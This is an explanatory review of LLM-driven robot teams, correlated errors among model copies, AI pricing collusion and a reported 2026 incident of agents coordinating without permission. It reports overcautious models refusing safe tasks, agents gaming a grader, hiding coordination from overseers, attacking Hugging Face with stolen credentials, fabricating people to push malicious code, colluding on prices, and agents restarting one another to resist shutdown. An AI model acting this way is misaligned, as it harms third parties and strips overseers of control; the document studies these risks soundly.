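Ravichandran and colleagues tested their system, SPINE-HT, with real robots in a busy office park. In one mission, a user reported a chemical barrel near some people and asked the team to set up communications, map the area and report back. The team consisted of a fast four-legged robot with a camera (Spot), a rugged wheeled robot without one (Husky), a smaller wheeled robot with a strong radio (Jackal) and a drone. The system repeats five steps:

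1. **Writing subtasks.** GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, reads the order, a description of the robots and a rough map. It chooses from a fixed list of behaviours, such as "navigate" and "inspect", and notes which subtasks must wait for others.
2. **Checking them.** An ordinary program checks whether each subtask is possible. To inspect an object, for instance, a robot needs a path to it on the current map. If there is no path, the program returns an error and the model tries again.
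3. **Assigning robots.** A linear program finds the assignment with the lowest total cost, Σᵣ Σₜ Cᵣₜ Xᵣₜ. Xᵣₜ is 1 if robot r gets subtask t and 0 if it doesn't. The cost Cᵣₜ is the distance the robot would have to travel, or 1,000 if it can't do the subtask. Suppose an object that needs a close look is 20 m from Husky and 30 m from Spot. Spot gets the job at a cost of 30, because Husky has no camera and would cost 1,000.
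4. **Moving.** On the ground robots, standard navigation software plans a path, avoids obstacles and turns the path into speed commands for the motors. The language model never sets a speed.
5. **Reporting back.** The robots add what they find to a shared map. The system sends the changes to the model as text, along with any failed subtasks, and the model revises the plan.

In the spill mission, the model first sent Jackal to set up communications, Husky to explore rough ground and the drone to map distant areas. Jackal found a person, so the model told Spot to explore an area the drone had found and then check the person for injuries. Spot found the barrel on the way, and the model moved the barrel inspection to the front of its list.

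SPINE-HT succeeded in 14 of 16 real missions, with teams of two to four robots. It used 15% more subtasks than an expert who gave step-by-step instructions. In a separate test on six missions, it failed every time without the feedback in step 5. All six missions still succeeded when the language model, instead of the linear program, assigned subtasks to the robots. But the model ignored distances, so the share of subtasks that went to the best robot fell from about 90% to 80%.

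There were two main kinds of failure. In one case, the model named a destination that didn't exist. The checking program (step 2) rejected it, but the model couldn't produce a workable plan and the mission ended. In another, a robot reported that it couldn't complete a subtask, and the model misinterpreted the report and reported the mission as a success. The checking program can check whether a robot can carry out a subtask, but not whether the subtasks together accomplish what the user wanted. Ravichandran and colleagues consider that an open problem.

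The Applied Physics Laboratory's own system leaves more of the planning to conventional software. In *FLEET* (2025), by Rivera, Byrd and colleagues, a language model estimates how long each subtask will take and scores each robot's suitability for it from 0 to 1. A scheduler then looks for the plan that finishes soonest. On simulated household tasks that required particular abilities, the scheduler alone raised the success rate only from 25% to 27%, but adding the model's scores raised it to 67%. Across all types of task, FLEET averaged 59%, only slightly better than the 57% for SMART-LLM, in which a single model planned everything.

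Rivera and colleagues also tried FLEET on two Spot robots, one with a thermal camera and one with a colour camera. The robots took turns inspecting a bucket of ice and a traffic cone with a heat pad under it. The paper gives no success rate for these trials. *Heads-Up, Hands-Off Medic-Robot Teaming with Foundation Models and Agentic AI* (Handelman, August 2026) described FLEET and a related method as still at a low level of technical readiness.

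### One central model or one per robot

Both systems use a central planner, and a 2023 comparison across four scenarios supports that choice. According to *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026), the comparison found that central planning succeeded more often and used far fewer tokens. Robots that negotiate in ordinary language have to read one another's messages, and long conversations use more tokens and make the robots' answers less stable.

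*Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Khatana, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs in a setup with no negotiation. Two simulated vehicles each had to visit two, five or nine places and return, while staying at least 7 m apart. In one version, a single model planned both routes. In the other, each vehicle had its own model, and a program compared the routes. If the routes came too close, the program sent the place and time of the conflict to one model, which replanned while the other kept its route.

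The central model planned faster when there were few stops, but its advantage shrank as the number of stops grew. The planning time for the separate models is averaged over the two models, so it understates their total computation. Two vehicles are also too few to show how either design performs with a large team.

A central model has to read reports from every robot, so its context grows with the team. *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each robot its own model. The robots describe their abilities and elect a leader, which proposes how to divide the work. Each robot then chooses its own actions. Yu and colleagues compared this with a conventional search program that could use all the robots' observations. On the hardest packing tasks with two types of robot, the search always succeeded, while DynaHMRC with GPT-4o succeeded 28% of the time. With four types, the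 search never finished within the step limit, and DynaHMRC succeeded 56% of the time. Searching through joint actions becomes impractical for larger teams, but a central language model doesn't search this way, so the comparison is weak evidence of when one would fail.

Delay depends mostly on where the model runs. In *Uni-LaViRA* (2026), ground robots ran their models on board, but a drone couldn't carry a powerful enough computer and had to use a remote one. When the drone planned only a short way ahead, its plan was out of date by the time the next observation arrived, and it sometimes hovered while it planned again. SPINE-HT's central model also runs remotely, but only the base station needs an internet connection, and the robots can temporarily lose contact with the base station during a mission.

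Separate models can also make mistakes because no robot has all the facts. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks*, Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave three simulated robots different camera views and private facts, and asked them to decide whether a task was safe. In one kitchen task, a robot knew that Bob reacts to cow's milk. That fact mattered only if the team also worked out that the sandwich needed cheese and that the cheese came from cow's milk. The robots exchanged messages for ten rounds and then took a majority vote.

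Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 luna, averaged 75% accuracy in the kitchen, 61% in a living room and 49% in a bedroom. A team that always refused would have scored 50%. The bedroom was hardest because the robots had to find records about a patient's medicine, and they made most of their wrong decisions there without all the information they needed. In the living room, GPT-5.6 luna's accuracy rose from 55% to 100% when every robot received all the images and facts, so the model could judge the danger once it had the evidence. When a team discussion ended in a wrong decision, the robots had usually shared the relevant facts in time, but their teammates often ignored the facts, disputed them or drew the wrong conclusion.

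A fixed discussion procedure raised accuracy by up to 42 percentage points. The robots asked about gaps in their knowledge and shared their facts before assessing each safety condition and voting. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were nearly perfect in the household tests without this procedure. In a harder test, where robots in a hospital decided whether a patient could safely enter an MRI scanner, the procedure improved the two models' accuracy by 8 and 17 points, respectively. The test had only 12 cases, so these gains amount to one and two more correct decisions.

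The procedure also made cheaper models more competitive. In the living room, GPT-5.6 luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 5 to 7 points of their makers' strongest models, at 1/33 and 1/4 of the cost, respectively. An operator who owns all the robots can avoid the problem by sending everything to one model. Robots with different owners may have to keep some information private, so they still need a reliable way to confer.

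### What the layers below the model secure

In SPINE-HT, the language model proposes subtasks and conventional software turns them into movement. *Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications* (Raptis, Kapoutsis and Kosmatopoulos, 2025) reviews 30 systems tested on real robots and describes this division as common. A safety filter, such as the barrier functions described earlier, can be added as a layer below that software.

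Fixed rules can also control the order of actions. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) uses a humanoid to handle objects and a four-legged robot to transport them. The software accepts only four types of job, and in a carrying job the four-legged robot can't leave until the humanoid has loaded it. In the design by Qin and colleagues, each robot keeps its own safety policy, which a request from another robot can't relax. A robot can therefore refuse a bad command, even from the central planner.

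If the sensors are accurate enough and the robots can brake in time, the lower layers can guarantee that robots never collide or enter a forbidden zone, whatever the language model proposes. If the model sends two robots to the same spot, they will stop short of each other and the task will fail.

Checking the plan in advance isn't enough for this guarantee. Khatana and colleagues' program compares predicted routes, but real robots drift from them. The plan may also be based on wrong information about the room. In *CoPlanVLM* (2026), a model planned paths for two small wheeled robots from an overhead image, and 15 of 18 physical trials succeeded. In the other three, the model had missed an obstacle or left part of an area uncovered. A safety filter with its own sensors could stop a robot in front of a missed obstacle, but it wouldn't detect that the robot had skipped part of the room.

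A robot can also do harm without hitting anything. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." The robot could put the knife on the table or in a drawer. Both plans obey the instruction and avoid collisions, but a knife on the table is within the child's reach. Engineers could add a rule about knives and children, but they would need another rule for every such hazard. In another of the paper's examples, a robot wipes a television with a cloth soaked in cleaning fluid, which may drip onto the screen.

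Bajrami (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, proposes that language models handle dangers that depend on context, while fixed monitors enforce hard limits. These limits shouldn't depend on the model's judgement, because researchers have manipulated robots run by language models into unsafe acts (*When Coding Agents Get Arms*, 2026).

### How well models judge physical danger

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on tasks like the one with the knife. Each task contained actions that were dangerous only in certain circumstances, and the models had to infer these dangers. A program checked whether each plan worked and whether it was safe. On the 1,044 hardest tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to find a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but its plans were dangerous on more than 28% of tasks. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, but nearly one in five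 of its workable plans was dangerous.

Among the 18 open models, the ability to plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with size, while the ability to avoid danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. The share of tasks a model completed safely was close to the product of the two. A model that finds a workable plan 90% of the time and avoids danger 50% of the time will complete about 45% of tasks safely. If its planning improves, it will complete more tasks safely even if its ability to avoid danger stays the same.

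*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November 2026. Each of its 1,632 tasks shows a robot's surroundings in a single image or a sequence of images from generated video. The model can proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure or call for human help. An answer counts as fully correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies any hazard and proposes a suitable next action. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences.

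The results on sequences show two opposite kinds of error:

| Model | Fully correct | Went ahead when it shouldn't have | Held back when it was safe to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.6% | 75.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B after safety training | 24.6% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

The strongest models rarely went ahead when they shouldn't have, but they often restricted tasks that needed no restriction. Safety training tripled the small Qwen model's overall score, but the model went from going ahead too often to being far too cautious. It held back in 72% of safe situations, which would make a robot of little use.

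Recognising a hazard also doesn't ensure that a model can deal with it. When GPT-6 Astra chose the right response and identified the risk on sequences that called for precautions, its proposed action or precautions were still inadequate in 27.1% of cases. Another AI model graded these answers and agreed with human experts about 93% of the time. The benchmark tests one robot's decisions at a time, so it leaves out errors that arise when a team has to pool its information.

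## Identical agents, correlated choices and price collusion

Many of the teams in earlier sections consist of identical robots or copies of one language model. Copies are cheap and easy to replace, but they tend to make the same choice at the same time. This causes trouble when they need to take different roles or catch one another's mistakes. It can also help sellers keep prices high when they should be competing.

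### Two robots face to face

Suppose two identical robots without names face each other in an empty room and have to choose a leader. Each sees the same thing, a robot 1 m ahead. A deterministic rule gives the same output for the same input, so the robots either both claim the lead or both wait. Messages don't help, because both robots send the same one. As long as they act at the same time, their views stay identical after every move, and they can never choose a leader.

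Angluin proved a general version of this in 1980 for processors linked in a ring. In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh explain it with a ring of four. Opposite processors are always in the same state, so when one identifies itself as the leader, the one opposite does too.

According to *Pattern Formation by Robots with Inaccurate Movements* (2020), identical robots can choose a leader by a deterministic rule unless their starting layout has rotational symmetry with no robot at the centre, or mirror symmetry with no robot on the mirror line. Three robots at the corners of an equilateral triangle therefore can't choose a leader this way, but a fourth robot in the middle could lead. In *Deterministic Leader Election Among Disoriented Anonymous Sensors*, Dieudonné, Levé and colleagues (2012) give the example of an arrowhead, which is symmetric but still allows a leader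 because it has a single robot at its tip.

Symmetry can also appear while the robots move. In theoretical models that treat robots as points, two robots may land on the same spot. Maiti, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Sum Uniform Coverage Problem by Autonomous Mobile Robots*, show that such a pair may never separate, because both see the same surroundings and compute the same move.

If the robots have different identifiers, the one with the higher number can lead. Other starting data, such as battery charge, can be used in the same way unless the values happen to be equal. Robots can also choose a leader by chance. In Itai and Rodeh's method, each of the *a* remaining contenders volunteers with probability 1/*a*. A sole volunteer becomes the leader. If several volunteer, only they stay in the contest, and if none do, all the remaining contenders try again. Two robots succeed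 in half of all rounds, so they need two rounds on average, and even very large groups need only about 2.4. No fixed number of rounds is certain to be enough, but after ten rounds the chance that two robots are still tied is about 1 in 1,000. The random choices must be independent, because two robots whose random number generators start from the same seed will make the same choice in every round.

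### The same choice from many copies

LLM agents sample their output, which gives them randomness that identical robots lack, but a model may favour one answer so strongly that sampling hardly matters. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on the game-building task described earlier, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Any two of the 30 agents, picked at random, would have shared that name about 35% of the time. If each agent had added a random four-digit number to its branch name, any two agents' numbers would have matched in one case in 10,000.

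Anthropic saw similar overlap in open-ended work. Several agents in a writing workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In another test, agents had to build something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that compiles itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

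Copies of the same model can make identical choices. In a pricing experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 ran 220 simulated firms and opened at a price of 2.50 every time, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at 3.00 for all 220 of its firms. The other two models' choices varied a good deal, so not all language models choose from such a narrow range.

Making the same choice helps when agents need to match, such as when they must settle on one number, but it does harm when they all take the same risk. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. For example, two players might earn 3 points each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. Defecting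 earns a high reward only if the partner is still cooperating. The agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

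### Why voting among copies adds little

A majority vote corrects mistakes only if the voters make different ones. Suppose each copy of a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time. In the middle column below, the copies are all right or all wrong together on half of the questions and err independently on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between their errors.

| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, correlation 0.5 | Majority wrong, identical errors |
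|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% | 10% |

Nine voters almost eliminate mistakes if their errors are independent. But when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error rate can't fall below 5% no matter how many copies vote, because extra voters help only on questions where they can differ. Correlated errors are also a weakness of the Byzantine limits described earlier.

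### The Bertrand game

Agents that are supposed to compete can also benefit from making the same choice. Economists study this with the Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices at the same time and customers respond. In the simplest version, the goods are identical and everyone buys from the cheapest seller.

Suppose two shops buy an item for $10, and 100 customers will each pay up to $20 for one. If both charge $20, they split the customers and make $500 each. If one cuts its price to $19, it sells to all 100 customers and makes $900, while the other makes nothing. The other shop then has a reason to charge $18, and so on until the price is close to $10. In a single round, the competitive price is therefore close to cost.

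Sellers have less reason to undercut each other when they compete repeatedly. A shop that undercuts makes $900 once but may make almost nothing afterwards if its rival starts a price war. If both hold at $20, each makes $1,000 over two rounds. High prices can therefore last without any agreement, as long as each seller expects the other to respond to a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion.

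Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game with a wholesale price of 10 and had each maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

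The first result is clear evidence of collusion, because the agents wrote down their agreement. The second is harder to interpret, because competing sellers of identical goods would also end up with equal prices, just above cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above 10 the matched prices were. The difference between a written agreement and matching prices also matters in competition law, where the test is generally whether there was an agreement.

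### Earlier pricing software and newer agents

Pricing programs can keep prices high without a language model. Lee reviews a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which two programs that learned by trial and error settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both later returned to the high price. Other economists object that some such results arise because the programs stop exploring alternatives too soon, not because they have learned to cooperate.

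Assad and colleagues studied a real market, German petrol stations, and found that profit margins rose when both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 agents ran two competing firms for 300 rounds and quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, without communicating or being told to cooperate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that prices were substantially higher under a prompt that stressed long-run profit than under one mentioning that lower prices can increase sales, though both led to prices above the competitive level.

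Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to its market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used the version with identical goods, where most standard learning programs end up pricing near cost. LLM agents that saw recent prices, including their rival's, and set a new price each round could keep prices well above cost. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and revised a range of prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive level when they played against copies of themselves. A regulator who checked only the model and its prompt could therefore miss what keeps prices high.

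These markets are much simpler than real ones. The sellers usually have the same costs, data and goals, and no new competitor enters when prices rise. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether collusion survives when sellers are less alike in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Two patient agents based on DeepSeek-R1 priced 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of them cared mainly about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. Three patient agents priced 36% above the competitive level, four priced 11% above and five 3%.

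Anthropic's groups of up to eight agents had a private channel or a public board, and Keppo and colleagues' agents had neither, so the Anthropic results don't contradict this. Agents formed cartels in Andon Labs' vending simulations, which shows that a richer setting doesn't always prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues note that firms have started using language models to set prices too recently for public data to show what happens at scale.

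### Mixing models from different developers

If copies of one model think alike, an obvious remedy is to combine models from different companies. For checking answers, this helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the average correlation φ between the errors of *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

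k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%.

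Many of the items were ambiguous, and Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a separate task with fixed answers. Judges from the same developer were only slightly more correlated (0.44) than judges from different ones (0.39), and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth about four to six independent votes.

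Newer models may still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was only two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and more accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

A lower correlation also doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

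p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 20% and ρ is 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one model with another from a different family might lower ρ to 0.26 and the result to 8.2%. But if the replacement is wrong 25% of the time, the result is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is gone.

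Gorbett and colleagues measured this in 15 open models from five families, using probes, small programs that read each model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate model may therefore give a better second opinion than one from another company.

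Using different models in the same market also has inconsistent effects on prices. Lee put four firms in a market where customers don't all switch to the cheapest seller. Each unit cost 1.00, the competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the rest stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. The agents couldn't communicate. Lee ran each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. In the table, 0% means the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit.

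| Models running the four firms | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| 1 of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT firms had low profits because they charged so much that customers stopped buying, not because they competed. Across all mixtures, including those with GPT that the table omits, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Gemini started with a high price and soon stopped cutting it, which tended to pull its partners' prices up. Its partners then priced slightly below it and earned more. Only the market with all four models was clearly more competitive than the average uniform market. Lee used each company's cheapest model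 with little or no reasoning, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

Keppo and colleagues likewise found that a difference in model size hardly mattered. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion still set prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. When an LLM agent was paired with a conventional learning program, prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level, because the conventional program couldn't recognize the LLM agent's high prices as a signal to cooperate.

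## Groups that coordinate without permission

Unsanctioned coordination is cooperation that the agents' operator did not authorise, including cooperation among agents it meant to keep separate. The pricing agents in the previous section colluded in markets that researchers had built for them to share, whereas in July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate found one another by themselves. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board they had set up, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

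*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, covering most of the activity on the board.

### How the group formed

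The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. Each task names a program and one weakness in it, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all fetched software packages from one shared service, where they could see traces of one another's activity.

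Many of the tasks (30% to 40%, according to the test's creators) were accidentally impossible because the named weakness gave no way to reach the flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were nearly 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

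The agent that founded the main board spent hours on its task before concluding that the task was impossible. By then it had noticed that other agents used the same service and that it could leave text there, so late on 8 July it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning. The agents formed a group much as ants form a trail, by leaving marks in a place they all used. The founder apparently didn't realise that it had started this, and thought the others had discovered messaging at the same time.

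OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another in the same service since May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board, but they saw no need to stop the test. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service because agents had taken control of it. The replacement erased the old messages, but new agents had a board running two days later. About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded for using improvised channels.

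### How one agent came to assign work

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task as the founder joined the board. It had a much larger compute budget left, so the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. Identical robots can similarly choose a leader by comparing battery charge.

The newcomer thought the group was making "too many duplicate efforts" and began to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Many recipients split their assignments and passed parts on, like the contractors in Smith's contract net. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Nobody had given it any authority, and it could not force the others to obey. Other coordinators became more important during the attack itself.

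The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment. An agent could place a hold on a file or veto another's plan. When the agent responsible for one shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over. The first agent thanked it on returning. The countdown resembles the expiring locks described earlier. The rules didn't always work. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky plan.

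Cases of mistaken identity led some agents to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages in all. At least one reader acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Why agents risked their own tasks

Within hours, the agents had worked out what the flag should be for any task. They held off submitting it because they believed that the grader would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the named weakness. OpenAI's setup had no such check, so they could have passed immediately, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which compares the incident with research on human crowds, concludes that a group can coordinate well while holding false beliefs and pursuing unauthorised goals.

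Agents that had already seen the answer called themselves "poisoned" and thought they had little chance of passing. This made them good candidates for experiments that could end their own run but might teach the others something about the grading. If such an agent had a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each, the group would gain two passes on average and lose 0.02. An agent that cared only about its own score would still refuse, but many of these agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective".

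The coordinator told some agents to recruit others that had little budget left. One recruiter pressed a hesitant agent, saying it had nothing to lose and that its result would save hundreds. Another agent still had a very large budget but gave in to similar pressure, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others put their own task first. The agent that had first proposed one series of experiments cancelled its own experiment when it judged the risk too high.

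Several volunteers crashed or ended their runs this way. The group learned some details of how the grading worked, but by 13 July it hadn't found the general method of cheating it was looking for.

### The attack and its motives

This search led to the attack. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent showed it could read data from one of the company's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

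Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents expressed when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
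| Carrying out an assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The model labelled understanding the grader as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI (2026) had described the aim in its first public statement as obtaining test solutions. The two motives are hard to separate, since a record of an earlier attempt could show both the solution and how the grader treated it. Wijk and colleagues also had no time to check the labels carefully. Whichever motive was more common, most agents joined because they expected to get something useful for the test, and relatively few cited an order.

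The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner. A fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the agent that had asked complied.

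No agent tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered it, but thought that reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, with the same group they were worried about.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it with the attack a day later.

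### Missing safeguards and the terms of the investigation

To measure the models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI ran them with reduced refusals of hacking requests and without the safeguards in its products. Anderson writes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems. Some network alerts still worked, but OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

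In preliminary tests after the incident, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software from its products. The attack is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary users' agents would do this, but better evidence about research runs, in which developers test their most capable models with fewer protections.

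OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation, including its dates (26 June to 13 July), and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues agreed to seven questions, which didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They took no payment but accepted free computing credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

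Because there were so many records, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

### Mythos 5 agents that left notes for later runs

A smaller case shows that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on simulated computer networks, for 122 runs in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

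In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

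As at OpenAI, the agents were in separate sandboxes but could all write to a place the others could read. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe the task had no permitted solution, but this can't be the whole explanation, because others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI had allowed the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. It is unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

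### Safe members, unsafe group

A group can lack a safety property that every member has, which is called non-composition. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved this for corrigibility, the property of allowing humans to oversee and correct an agent, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. An agent that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to defer to the user, who knows better. Agrawal and colleagues showed that agents that would each defer when alone may stop deferring when they have to consider one another's choices.

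Suppose an agent finds a concert ticket. There is an 80% chance that its user wants the ticket, in which case buying it gains 10 points, and a 20% chance that the user doesn't, in which case buying it loses 10. If the agent buys at once, it gains 6 points on average. If it asks first, the user stops the bad purchases and the average is 8, so the agent asks.

Now suppose two agents with different users find the same last ticket. Asking takes time, so an agent that buys at once gets the ticket before one that asks first. If both buy at once, or both ask and still want the ticket, it goes to one of them at random. The table gives the first agent's average score.

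| | Other agent asks | Other agent buys at once |
|---|---|---|
| First agent asks | 4.8 | 0 |
| First agent buys at once | 6 | 3 |

An agent scores higher by buying at once than by asking its user first, whatever the other agent does. Both agents therefore buy without asking and average 3 points, although they would each average 4.8 if both asked. They are still as uncertain about their users, and as loyal to them, as before. The seller could solve the problem by holding the ticket for whichever agent arrives first until its user replies. Asking would then score higher in both columns, 4.8 against 3.6 and 4 against 3.

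Agents with a single owner can have a similar problem even when they don't compete. If two agents each obey an order to stop, but each must also restart the other after a failure, an operator who stops them one at a time will never shut both down.

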